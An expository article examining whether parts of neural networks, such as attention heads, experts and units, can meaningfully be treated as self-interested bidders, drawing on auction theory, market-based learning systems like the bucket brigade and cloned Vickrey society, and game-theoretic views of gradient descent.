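# Treating a neural network's internal components as self-interested bidders

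## Network components and the vocabulary of auctions

Researchers sometimes describe the parts of a neural network as agents that compete, place bids and respond to prices. *Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game* (Chakrabarti and Balachundar, 2026), for example, treats the attention heads of a language model as players in a game, each with a strategy and a payoff. An attention head is a handful of matrices, so describing it this way needs some defence.

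A *component* is any part of a network chosen for study, and the *bidder model* is the description of a component as an agent that bids for a scarce resource to raise its own payoff. It is an open question whether the bidder model predicts anything that a plain account of the arithmetic does not. It is also unclear whether theorems about truthful bidding, which economists proved for agents with preferences, apply to matrices. The answers may depend on how designers trained the system. In some systems, they give each module a *private payoff*, a quantity used to train only that module, which can differ from the other modules' payoffs. In an ordinary network, they train all the parts together on a single error measure, the *shared loss*.

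### The parts of a transformer

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called its *parameters* or *weights*. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Most language models use a design called the *transformer*.

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The length of the list is the number of *dimensions*, which runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module computes a new vector from several token positions and adds it to the vector already there. Next a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which handles every position separately, computes another vector and adds that too. The vector at any point is therefore the original token vector plus everything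 that the layers have added so far. This running sum is the *residual stream*. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs, to a communication channel and its dimensions to bandwidth. An MLP typically has four times as many *neurons* (its internal units) as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have fed into the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one. Elhage and colleagues expect bandwidth to be "in very high demand", and they saw hints that some heads and neurons free up dimensions by adding the negative of what an earlier layer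 put there. The economic term "demand" here means only that there are many outputs and few dimensions.

An attention module consists of several *attention heads* that run in parallel, and each head moves information from some token positions to others. For each token, the head computes a score for every position it can draw on. It then turns the scores into shares with a function called *softmax*, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head uses the shares to compute a weighted average of vectors, one from each position, then multiplies the average by a final matrix and adds the product to the stream.

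Because the shares always add up to one, raising the last score from 0 to 2 cuts the first share from 0.67 to 0.42, even though the first position's score stays the same. In a sense, then, positions within one head compete with each other. The module adds the outputs of different heads together, with no fixed total across them.

Some transformers replace the single MLP of a layer with a *mixture of experts*, a set of separate subnetworks called *experts*. A learned *router* picks a few of them to process each token. In the standard form, described in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), the router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix and adds a constant for each expert, which gives one score per expert. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by a softmax over those k scores. This arrangement is meant to save computation. Kimi K2,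 for example, has 384 routed experts per layer and uses 8 of them for each token, and about 33 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters are active at a time (Li, 2026, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*).

### Features and circuits

Designers build heads and experts into a network, while researchers look for features and circuits afterwards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore classifies features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses.

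*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current uses of the word "feature", including a single neuron and a node in a circuit. The most useful sense for questions of competition is a direction in the space of a network's vectors that is associated with some concept. Multiplying a vector and the direction entry by entry and adding the products measures how strongly the feature is present in that vector. With a direction of (0.6, 0.8), the vector (3, 4) scores 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 and the vector (4, −3) scores 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the feature is strong in the first and absent from the second.

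If the hypothesis that concepts are directions is right, adding more of a concept's direction to the stream should push the model's output towards that concept. Researchers have used this method to steer models towards and away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation with known exceptions, and warn that a direction which steers refusal may not be the only way the model represents refusal. A related hypothesis, *superposition*, holds that networks use overlapping directions to store more features than they have dimensions.

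A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation. In a well-known example, two attention heads in different layers let a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

Circuits have less definite boundaries than the name suggests. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, using two extraction methods. With heads and whole MLPs as the units, switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off other tasks' circuits under one method, and by 5.4 points more under the other. They also measured overlap, the fraction of the components in either of two circuits that are in both. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, but the two methods' circuits for the *same* task overlapped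 by only 0.23. When Li and Subramani used single neurons as the units, the circuits became specific to their tasks, but few of the neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next. Treating circuits as rival bidders requires first deciding which components belong to each bidder, and on this evidence the answer depends a good deal on the method.

### Loss and gradient descent

The parameters get their values in training. The *loss* measures how wrong the network's output is. For a language model it is usually the cross-entropy, which at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11.

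*Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. For each parameter, the training program computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter alone increases, then moves the parameter slightly in the opposite direction. If the gradient is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the parameter falls by 0.02, which lowers the loss by roughly 0.04. The program updates all the parameters at once and repeats the process over a very large amount of text.

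As Li points out, an expert gets no gradient from a token that the router does not send to it, so an expert that is rarely selected may go untrained for a long time. People understandably compare experts to firms looking for customers.

### Bids, payments and payoffs

The economic terms come from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules shape the behaviour of people with private information. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) gives the founding definition of a mechanism, by the economist Leonid Hurwicz. He defined it as a game in which participants send messages, such as bids in an auction, and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages.

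The *item* is whatever is for sale. A bidder's *valuation*, v, is what winning the item is worth to her before any payment. Roughgarden (2016), in *Mechanism Design Basics*, calls this her "maximum willingness-to-pay" and assumes that only she knows it. Her *bid* is the amount she reports, which may differ from v. The *payment*, p, is what the auction's rules charge the winner, which may differ from her bid. Her *utility*, the auction version of a payoff, is v − p if she wins and 0 if she loses. A single number inside a network, such as a router's score, cannot stand for all four of these quantities.

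An *externality* is a cost or benefit that one participant's choice creates for others but that is not part of that participant's own payoff. Smoke from a factory is the usual example. Chakrabarti and Balachundar use the word for the waste when one attention head duplicates another.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, because no driver gains by switching sides alone. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that auctions in which buyers and sellers both name prices tend to have many equilibria, some of them with very little trade.

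A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if reporting one's true valuation is a best choice for every participant. Many reasonable-looking mechanisms lack this property. In the Academy's example, Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy. They name prices simultaneously, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose the piano is worth 400 to Erika and 600 to Peter. If both are honest, the price is 500 and each gains 100. If Erika instead names 500, the price rises to 550 and she gains 150. Peter has the same reason to name less than 600. When both misstate their valuations in this way, they miss some sales that would have benefited both. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then even in the best equilibrium the Academy describes, they trade only when Peter's valuation exceeds Erika's by at least 0.25.

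### A second-price auction with three bidders

In a *second-price auction*, also known as a Vickrey auction after the economist William Vickrey, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This rule is incentive compatible. Suppose that Ruth, Omar and Lena submit sealed bids for a lamp that is worth 10 to Ruth, 7 to Omar and 4 to Lena. If all three bid their valuations, Ruth wins and pays 7, so her utility is 3 and the other two have 0. The table shows the result when one of them bids something other than their valuation and the other two still bid theirs.

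| Bidder (valuation) | Untrue bid | Result | Utility | Utility from the true bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (10) | 15 | wins, pays 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Ruth (10) | 8 | wins, pays 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Ruth (10) | 6 | loses | 0 | 3 |
| Omar (7) | 12 | wins, pays 10 | −3 | 0 |
| Omar (7) | 9 | loses | 0 | 0 |
| Omar (7) | 5 | loses | 0 | 0 |
| Lena (4) | 11 | wins, pays 10 | −6 | 0 |

A bidder can never do better by bidding something other than her true value, v, and she can do worse. Let m be the highest bid among her rivals. If she wins, she pays m, and her own bid does not affect m. Her bid decides only whether she buys at that price, and she wants to buy when m is below v and not when it is above. Bidding v gives that result. A higher bid changes the outcome only when m lies between v and the bid, in which case she wins at a loss of m − v. A lower bid changes the outcome only when m lies between the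 bid and v, in which case she misses a gain of v − m.

The argument does not assume that the rivals are honest or sensible, so bidding truthfully is a best choice whatever they do. This is a stronger property than a Nash equilibrium requires. If the winner paid her own bid instead, Ruth would gain nothing by bidding 10, so she would try to guess the lowest bid that still beats Omar's.

Ruth's payment also equals the loss she imposes on the other bidders, which is an externality. Without her, Omar would have won the lamp, which is worth 7 to him, so the others lose 7 in total when she wins, and she pays 7. This is why writers on neural networks who worry about externalities turn to prices. But the proof assumes that each bidder has a valuation and is worse off for paying.

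### Three questions for each component

Ruth is obviously a bidder, but we need to answer three questions before treating a head, an expert, a feature or a circuit as one.

1. *What could it gain or lose?* Ruth stands to gain v − p. A component needs some quantity that is its own in the same way, and it has to be possible to say what would make that quantity larger or smaller.
2. *What does it control?* Ruth sets her bid but not the price. For a component, the thing to find out is whether its own parameters determine how much of the resource it gets, or whether some other part of the network settles that.
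3. *Does it change what it controls in response to the gain?* Ruth, having lost with a bid of 6, would bid higher in the next auction. A component's parameters change too, in training, but they may change in response to something other than its own gain. The telling cases are those in which a change would raise the component's gain and worsen the shared loss.

A finding that components compete for a resource means only that the resource is limited and that more for one leaves less for another. It does not answer any of these questions. In the softmax example, the first token position lost more than a third of its share of attention when the last position's score rose, but a token position has no payoff that depends on that share. The head's matrices and the vectors in the stream set the scores, and training changes those matrices to lower the loss.

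## Learning systems built from modules that really pay and get paid

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have built learning systems out of modules that hold artificial money, bid for the right to act and pay when they win. The bidder model is literally true of these systems because the program computes each module's bid and subtracts its payment. Each module's private payoff is roughly the money it takes in minus the money it pays out.

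The designers wanted the payments to determine which steps deserve credit for a reward. A system that acts in many steps often receives a single reward at the end. If each module pays the one that acted before it, that reward passes back along the chain.

### Holland's bucket brigade

John Holland published the pioneering scheme of this kind, the *bucket brigade*, in 1985. *A Local Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Feedforward and Recurrent Networks* (Schmidhuber, 1989) summarizes it. The modules are rules, which Holland called classifiers. Each rule has a condition and a message, and all rules read from one shared list of messages, which are strings of 0s and 1s. A condition may leave some places open, so "1–0" matches both 100 and 110. The number of places it fixes, here two, is its *specificity*. Each rule also has a *strength*, a number that serves as its money.

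One cycle runs like this:

1. The program compares every message on the list with every rule's condition.
2. For each rule that matches, it computes a bid: specificity × strength × a small constant.
3. The highest bidders put their own messages on the list for the next cycle.
4. Each winner pays its bid, which the program takes from its strength and divides among the rules that acted in the previous cycle and set up the match.
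5. If a message triggers a useful action, such as moving a robot one step, an outside critic may add a reward to the strengths of the rules then active.

Suppose rules A, B and C always act in that order and C's action earns a reward of 50. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength. A's payment leaves the system because no rule acted before A.

| | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
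|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After run 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| After run 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| After run 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |

In the first run, only C gains. In the second, C is stronger, so it bids 14 instead of 10, and B receives the extra 4. In the third, some of the reward reaches A. The strengths settle when every rule receives as much as it pays, which in this example happens when all three bid 50.

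Winners in Holland's bucket brigade pay their own bids, so it is not a second-price auction. A formula sets each rule's bid, so a rule cannot lower its bid to save money, and a rule that has grown rich bids more even when a lower bid would win. Holland also used a genetic algorithm to build new rules out of successful old ones. According to Schmidhuber, as of 1989 nobody had proved that the bucket brigade must work as intended.

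### Two successors: connection weights as money, and bankruptcy

Schmidhuber's *neural bucket brigade* moved the payments into a neural network. Its units belong to small groups, and within each group only the unit with the largest input switches on. The connection weights serve as money. An active unit takes a small fraction (0.5% in the experiments) of the weight on its outgoing connections to the units that switch on next, and shares it among the incoming connections that switched it on. The total weight changes only when rewards from a critic add to it or when some is lost at the input units, so a connection can grow stronger only if another weakens or the critic adds weight.

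The method worked on small problems, but not very reliably. One task was to report whether exactly one of two inputs was on. Over 20 runs, the network needed an average of 619 presentations to find a solution, but five more training cycles could undo it. A stable solution took about 674 presentations of *each* of the four input patterns. Schmidhuber attributed the instability to the fact that training does not change the connections of losing units. A losing unit's input is therefore often only slightly smaller than the winner's, and a small payment it receives on another pattern can make it win instead.

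He also doubted that the procedure performs gradient descent on any sensible global measure of error. The system has the same parts as an ordinary neural network, and only its training rule makes it a market.

The Hayek machine is named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people coordinate knowledge that no central authority could collect. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum (1996) tested it on block-stacking puzzles. A module's price comes to estimate the future reward from using that module, and the module with the highest estimate acts next. A new module can enter the market only if its expected utility exceeds that of its direct competitors. Modules that run out of money leave the system.

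*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) also credits Baum with observing that a module should bid its *Q-value*, which is the immediate reward from its action plus the discounted value of the best possible continuation. For example, if an action earns 1 now and leads to a state from which the system can still earn 10, and a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of a reward now, the Q-value is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. When every module bids its Q-value, the highest bidder is always the one whose action is best for the whole system, so no central planner has to choose.

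The approach did well on its chosen puzzles. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2001) reports that a later version, which started from random computer code, solved almost all random block problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods stopped at 8 blocks or fewer. But this result does not show that self-interested bidding leads to Q-values in general, and Chang and colleagues knew of no earlier proof that it does.

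### The cloned Vickrey society

Chang and colleagues replaced the first-price rule with a second-price auction. Each of their modules has two parts. One is a fixed action, which turns the present state into the next one. The other is a *bidding policy*, which looks at the state and produces a bid, and this is the only part that learns. At each step the highest bidder acts, and its utility is:

utility = r + γ × (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid now)

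Here r is the action's immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. Losers get 0. The first two terms are the module's valuation, since they are what it receives for the state it produces, and the last term is its payment, so the formula is Ruth's v − p again. If r is 0, γ is 0.9, the highest bid at the next step is 0.8 and the runner-up's bid at this step is 0.5, the winner's utility is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22.

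In Ruth's auction, bidding one's true valuation is a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best whatever the others do. The same would hold for the modules if someone fixed each valuation at the module's Q-value in advance, but that would require already knowing the Q-values the system is supposed to find. In the formula above, a module's valuation instead depends on what other modules bid in the next auction.

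Suppose a module's action leads to a state worth 0.8, its strongest rival bids 0.5, and there is no discounting. If the module bids its Q-value, it wins and pays 0.5. It gains 0.3 if the highest bid in the next auction is 0.8, but loses 0.2 if that bid is a mistaken 0.3. Bidding the Q-value is a best choice only when the later modules bid their Q-values too, so it is a Nash equilibrium but no longer a dominant strategy.

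The result is somewhat stronger for tasks with a fixed last step. No auction follows that step, so the valuation is the reward and truthful bidding is dominant. Ruling out untruthful strategies there fixes the valuations one step earlier, and the argument can be repeated back to the start. Chang and colleagues show that bidding Q-values is the only Nash equilibrium that survives this elimination.

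The first of two remaining faults is the *market bubble*. A winner receives the next step's highest bid, but the module that made that bid pays only the second-highest. If the top two bids are 5 and 0.6, the previous winner receives 5, the present winner pays 0.6, and no module pays the other 4.4. The present winner loses nothing by bidding 5, and the earlier modules value the state at 5 even if it is worth only 0.7.

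The second fault is that the auction has bad equilibria as well as good ones. Suppose one module values winning at 1 and bids 100, while another values it at 2 and bids 0. The first wins, pays 0 and gains 1. The second could win only by bidding above 100, and it would then pay 100 for something it values at 2. Neither gains by changing only its own bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which the module with the lower valuation always acts.

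Chang and colleagues remedy both problems by giving every action at least two modules, which they call clones. Clones have the same action and so the same Q-value. If both bid that value, the two highest bids are equal, so the winner pays exactly what it bid and no money is created. A clone also discourages overbidding. If the module worth 1 and its clone both bid 100, the winner pays 100 and loses 99, so training pushes both bids down.

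This second repair depends on how the clones learn. If one clone bids 100 while its twin and the two modules worth 2 all bid 0, no module gains by changing its bid alone, so the four-module game still has the bad equilibrium. In the main experiments, however, the two clones shared the parameters of one bidding policy, so such unequal bids could hardly last. Chang and colleagues also tried clones with separate parameters and found little difference in overall performance.

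### Experiments with cloned bidders

In the experiments, each bidding policy was a neural network that output a probability distribution, from which the program drew a bid between 0 and 1. A standard reinforcement-learning method adjusted each network to increase its own module's utility.

The simplest test was a four-armed bandit, a choice among four actions with fixed rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The task has one step, so these rewards are also the modules' valuations. In each round, the program left out a random subset of modules to give the weaker ones a chance to win. Chang and colleagues compared the cloned society with uncloned ones that used a first-price auction, a second-price auction or no price. The cloned society's bids came closest to the four true values, and it also made the best choices. Without clones, bids in the second-price auction were more scattered, because a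 module worth 0.8 does equally well with any bid above 0.6.

The *Chain* task tested whether payments can pass a reward back to earlier winners. The system starts at the left end of a row of positions and receives 0.8 if it reaches the right end within 20 steps. Because the program draws bids at random, two clones rarely bid the same amount, so it matters which bid sets the payment. Chang and colleagues tried three payment rules. In the bucket-brigade rule, the current winner pays its own bid to the previous winner. In the plain Vickrey rule, the current winner pays the second-highest bid, but the previous winner receives the highest bid. In the *credit-conserving* rule, the current winner pays the second-highest bid and the previous winner receives that same amount.

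Without clones, no society found the best route, and bids under the bucket-brigade and credit-conserving rules fell almost to zero. With clones, both rules passed the reward back along the chain, and the credit-conserving rule learned fastest and came closer to the Q-values. The plain Vickrey rule produced bubbles even with clones, with the module for moving left outbidding the module for moving right. In the theorem, clones prevent bubbles at an equilibrium where they bid identically. When their bids only nearly match, the payment rule must also conserve money to prevent them.

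Two larger tests used the cloned society with the credit-conserving rule. In *Two Rooms*, the modules' actions were pretrained skills: opening a red door, reaching a green square and reaching a blue square. After the system learned to earn a reward at the green square, the experimenters moved the reward to the blue one. The society adapted much faster than a single learner that chose among the same three skills, and fewer of its parameters changed. Chang and colleagues propose that separate payoffs keep learning local, but they call the evidence suggestive, and the curves average only three runs.

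In the digit task, images of handwritten digits were rotated 60 degrees in either direction and then shifted in one of four directions. Six kinds of module, each with a clone, could rotate or shift the image. The society applied two of these operations and passed the result to a fixed classifier, earning 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. Its average return was 0.933, with a standard deviation of 0.014. The modules learned when to bid for a turn, but the designers supplied the operations and the classifier.

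### Markets with many goods

In all these systems, modules buy a single good, the right to act on the whole state. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025), a short paper of proposals, calls this a *deep market* and describes a complementary *wide market*, which splits the state into separate goods. Modules buy small amounts of the goods they use, transform them and sell the results, so many modules can work in parallel and none has to value the whole state. A wide market needs prices at which supply meets demand for every good at once. Computing these prices is often intractable, and the paper assumes a procedure that does it.

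Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also prove that a deep market can reproduce the computation of an ordinary fully connected network. Each layer becomes a module that turns one vector into the next, and the construction gives money only to modules whose parameters match the network's layers. The theorem is limited because someone must already know the right parameters to decide which modules get the money. It also covers only the computation of an output, and training in the market still works through bids and wealth rather than gradient descent.

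Prices resemble gradients more closely in how they are calculated. If a module makes 2 units of steel from an extra unit of ore and steel sells for 3, the ore is worth 6 to it. With many goods, the module multiplies the prices of its outputs by the rates at which its inputs change those outputs. This is the chain rule from calculus, which training programs also use to compute gradients through a network's layers. The same formula can therefore give a price in a market and a gradient in a network that has no buyers.

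### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Kempner Institute and other institutions, describes the newest system in this line. Every module is the same language model with fixed parameters but different prompts. Each module has one prompt for deciding whether to act in the current situation and another for deciding how to act. It also has a bid and an amount of wealth. The highest bidder among the modules that decide they should act is chosen. It acts, collects any reward and pays its bid to the previous winner, following Holland's payment rule.

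The modules pay rent between tasks, and the program deletes those whose wealth falls below zero. It creates replacements either by varying the prompts of rich modules (*exploitation*) or by rewriting the prompts of failed ones (*exploration*). During testing, it switches off all payments and uses the auction only to choose which module acts.

The program sets each module's bid permanently when the module first becomes eligible, slightly above the highest competing bid, so that every new module wins at least one auction. In the paper, the model's judgement is only a yes or a no, although a press account from the institute, *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), describes the agents as estimating how well suited they are and bidding accordingly. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language models choose their own bids, and tried Holland's method of bidding in proportion to wealth,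 but fixed bids worked better than either.

Each module's bid is frozen, but the population's bids still move towards the right values as modules disappear and new ones enter. A module loses money and disappears if it bids more than its action brings in. If it bids less, it makes a profit, so the program tends to copy it with a slightly higher bid. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid in a recurring situation ends up between the value of the best available module and one entry increment below it. The proof assumes that payoffs are stable and that the program keeps some chance of producing a nearly best module whenever bids are too low.

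They tested the system on five kinds of task, using two language models for the mathematics.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0% (up from 15.9%) | 51.9%, the same model working alone |
| Competition mathematics, Gemma 2 9B | 45.1% (up from 4.2%) | 44.3%, the same model working alone |
| Financial research | 60.0% (up from 45.0%) | 45.0%, one agent with all the tools |
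| Scientific research | 8.5% on average, 20.0% at best | 1.8% on average, 5.0% at best, for a self-improving agent system |
| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1, one agent with the same model |
| Data-transfer cost (lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 at best | 930, an evolutionary coding agent |

These results are good for modules that each have only one tool or can write only short outputs. But the 57.0% in mathematics came from the best run, and the average was 43.9%, below what the Llama model scored alone. According to John, the researchers still plan to compare such societies with single models on equal computing budgets.

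It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the auction. On the financial questions, Qi and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time. The full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.0% without the auction, 33.5% without exploitation and 26.0% without exploration. The test set had 20 questions, so removing the auction lowered the average score by slightly less than one question. On this evidence, most of the improvement comes from bankruptcy and replacement, and little comes from bidding.

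### The three questions for modules that hold money

All these modules pass the first test, because each has its own quantity that falls when it pays and rises when it is paid. They differ on the other two tests.

| System | What sets the bid | What changes after a gain or a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | A formula applied to the rule's strength | The strength, and so the next bid |
| Neural bucket brigade | The weights of the incoming connections | Those weights |
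| Hayek machine | An estimate of future reward | The estimate, and whether the module survives |
| Cloned Vickrey society | The module's own bidding network | That network's parameters |
| Economy of Minds | A rule that the program applies once, on entry | Wealth, and through it which modules survive |

The cloned Vickrey society fits the bidder model best. Its modules' parameters set their bids, and training changes those parameters to raise each module's own utility. The traders in Economy of Minds are by far the most capable, but they do not set their own bids. The adjustment happens through changes in the population of traders, much as an industry can become more efficient because bad firms close, even if no firm changes its prices.

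The third question concerned cases where a module's gain differs from the system's, and Chang and colleagues built one in their *Duality* task. The task has two positions, with a trap to the left of the first. At the second position, the go-left module earns 0.5 and moves the system to the first position, while the go-right module earns 0.3 and leaves the system where it is. At the first position, the go-right module earns 0.5 and moves the system back to the second. The best plan is to alternate between the two positions, which earns 0.5 a step.

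Without clones, the credit-conserving rule leaves the system earning 0.3 a step instead of 0.5, even though every module bids truthfully. The go-left module would fall into the trap at the first position, so it bids 0 there. This is the second-highest bid, so a module that brings the system to the first position receives 0. Winning at the second position is therefore worth only 0.5 to the go-left module. The go-right module earns 0.3 by staying at the second position and then sells the position back to itself at the runner-up's bid of 0.5, so it values winning at 0.8 (ignoring discounting). It outbids the go-left module at every step and gains 0.3 each time. Clones fix this by raising the second-highest bid at the first position to what that position is worth.

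Qi and colleagues find a similar gap in their own system. Payments within a group of colluding modules cancel out, so the group can survive as long as it does not lose money to outsiders, and it may even form a monopoly. In both systems, the gap can arise only where there is a private payoff, and it marks the boundary between one bidder and the next. A single bidding network in the cloned society has many parameters, but they all serve one module's utility and do not pay each other. Chang and colleagues make the same point about ordinary networks, whose weights share one optimisation problem rather than each having its own.

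## What gradient descent gives each component to maximise

*Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (Balduzzi, 2016) describes an ordinary neural network as a game, although no money changes hands in it. The players are the network's units, meaning its individual neurons. A unit's move is its choice of incoming weights, and its loss is the loss of the whole network. Each unit's loss function has its own symbol to show which unit's weights are being considered, but the functions are all the same.

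For a unit with 100 incoming weights, the gradient of "its" loss is exactly the 100 entries for those weights in the gradient of the shared loss. If every unit follows its own gradient, the weights therefore change exactly as they do in ordinary training.

This is a *potential game*, in which a single function tracks how much any player gains by changing its own choice. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) points out that when players in such a game each descend their own loss, together they descend a single function. Here that function is the shared loss, so no change can help one unit and hurt another.

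The construction is still useful for analysis. Balduzzi (2015), in *Deep Online Convex Optimization by Putting Forecaster to Sleep*, shows that when the loss is a squared error, training each active unit is a small regression problem. Suppose the target is 10, the paths that bypass a unit contribute 4, and the later layers multiply the unit's output by 2. The unit's best output is 3, since 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, and an output of 4 gives a squared error of 4. The loss is *convex*, or bowl-shaped, as a function of one active unit's weights, although it has a complicated shape as a function of all the weights together. This helps the analysis because mathematicians have strong theorems about convex problems.

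### Equilibria of a shared loss

Units with the same objective can still get stuck at a poor solution. For example, two units in series with weights a and b multiply the network's input by ab. If the input and the target are both 1, the loss is (1 − ab)². When both weights are 0, the loss is 1, and changing either weight alone leaves ab at 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though setting both weights to 1 would reduce the loss to 0.

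*On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) gives the general result that in a potential game, every local minimum of the common function is a local Nash equilibrium, but some local Nash equilibria are not minima. Gradient descent usually avoids the bad equilibrium in this example. If both weights start at 0.1, the gradient pushes them away from 0. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020) likewise notes that potential games can have Nash equilibria that gradient learning cannot converge to.

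Gradient descent uses only slopes, so it stops wherever every slope is zero. At such a *stationary point*, no unit can lower the loss to first order by a small change of its own. Stationary points include minima, maxima, and saddle points like the one above. Saying that the units are in equilibrium to first order therefore means that the gradient is zero, which is how the end of training is usually described without reference to games.

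### Regret and correlated equilibrium

Balduzzi's main theorem uses a weaker kind of equilibrium, the *coarse correlated equilibrium*. In a *correlated equilibrium*, players follow a common signal, such as a traffic light, and no player gains by ignoring it. In the coarse version, no player would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed choice.

The theorem also uses *regret*. If a unit's average loss over training was 0.50, and its best fixed weights would have given 0.45 against the same moves by the other units, its regret is 0.05. If no unit's regret exceeds 0.05, the whole history of the weights, treated as a probability distribution, is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within 0.05.

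Balduzzi shows that under gradient descent, each unit's regret is at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of rounds in which the unit was active. He also argues, more briefly, that the weights converge to a stationary point of the loss. The results cover networks whose activation functions (which units apply to their summed inputs) are made of certain straight pieces, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. They don't cover transformers, because the softmax in an attention head is curved.

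A rectifier unit whose summed input is negative outputs 0 and gets no gradient. Balduzzi counts it as inactive for that round, so a unit that is never active has no regret. He acknowledges this problem and considers it mild in practice. But such a unit meets the equilibrium condition perfectly while contributing nothing, so low regret is a poor measure of how well a component is doing.

### An exact match with Nash equilibria

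*Deep Learning Games* (Schuurmans and Zinkevich, 2016) establishes a one-to-one match between the stationary points of training and the Nash equilibria of a game. In this game, one *protagonist* per unit chooses that unit's weights, and all protagonists have the same utility. The game also needs an *antagonist* with the opposite utility, which replaces the loss curve with a straight line that never rises above it, and players called *zannis*, which do the same for the activation functions.

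Suppose the loss is (1 − z)², where z is the network's output. If z is 0, the antagonist's best line is the tangent at that point, 1 − 2z. A protagonist facing this line can gain without limit by raising z, so z = 0 is not an equilibrium. If z is 1, the tangent is flat, so a protagonist gains nothing by changing z.

Once the extra players have fixed their linear approximations, each protagonist's payoff is linear in its own weights, so it can improve its payoff unless the slope is zero. The game's Nash equilibria therefore match the critical points of the training problem exactly, including saddle points, because the protagonists' payoffs don't reflect the curvature of the loss. Schuurmans and Zinkevich note that calculating the extra players' best responses amounts to the usual backward pass that computes gradients.

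The game did lead to a new training method, *regret matching*, in which each unit keeps a running total of how much better each available option would have done. The unit then mixes the options with positive totals in proportion to those totals and gives the rest no weight. On handwritten digits, a fully connected network trained this way had lower test error than networks trained with standard methods, and 32%, 26% and 63% of the weights in its three layers were zero. But Schuurmans and Zinkevich also limited the total size of each unit's weights, which itself favours zeros. They did not do this for the standard methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of regret matching.

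### Two units and a shared task

In all these games the protagonists or units share one objective. A small example shows what changes when they do not. Two units produce outputs a and b, which should add up to 1, and large outputs are costly:

joint loss = (1 − a − b)² + a² + b²

Joint training stops where both gradients are zero. For a, this means −2(1 − a − b) + 2a = 0, or 2a + b = 1. For b, it means a + 2b = 1, so a = b = 1/3.

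Now suppose each unit bears half the error but all of its own effort cost. The first unit's private cost is ½(1 − a − b)² + a², and the second's is ½(1 − a − b)² + b². The two still add up to the joint loss. Setting the first unit's gradient to zero gives −(1 − a − b) + 2a = 0, or 3a + b = 1, so the equilibrium is a = b = 1/4.

| Outputs (a, b) | Cost to first unit | Cost to second unit | Joint loss |
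|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 2/9, 1/3 | 0.148 | 0.210 | 0.358 |
| 1/4, 1/4 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.375 |

When both units output 1/3, the first can lower its own loss by cutting its output to 2/9, because the second unit bears half of the extra error. The same is true of the second unit. They end up at 1/4, where both have a higher loss than at 1/3. Economists call this *free-riding*.

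At the private equilibrium, a small increase in *a* would lower the second unit's loss at a rate of 0.5. The first unit's private gradient omits this benefit, but the gradient of the joint loss includes it, so joint training would keep raising *a*. Free-riding therefore requires private payoffs. Under a shared loss, each unit's gradient already includes its effect on everything in the loss, so there is no externality for a price to correct.

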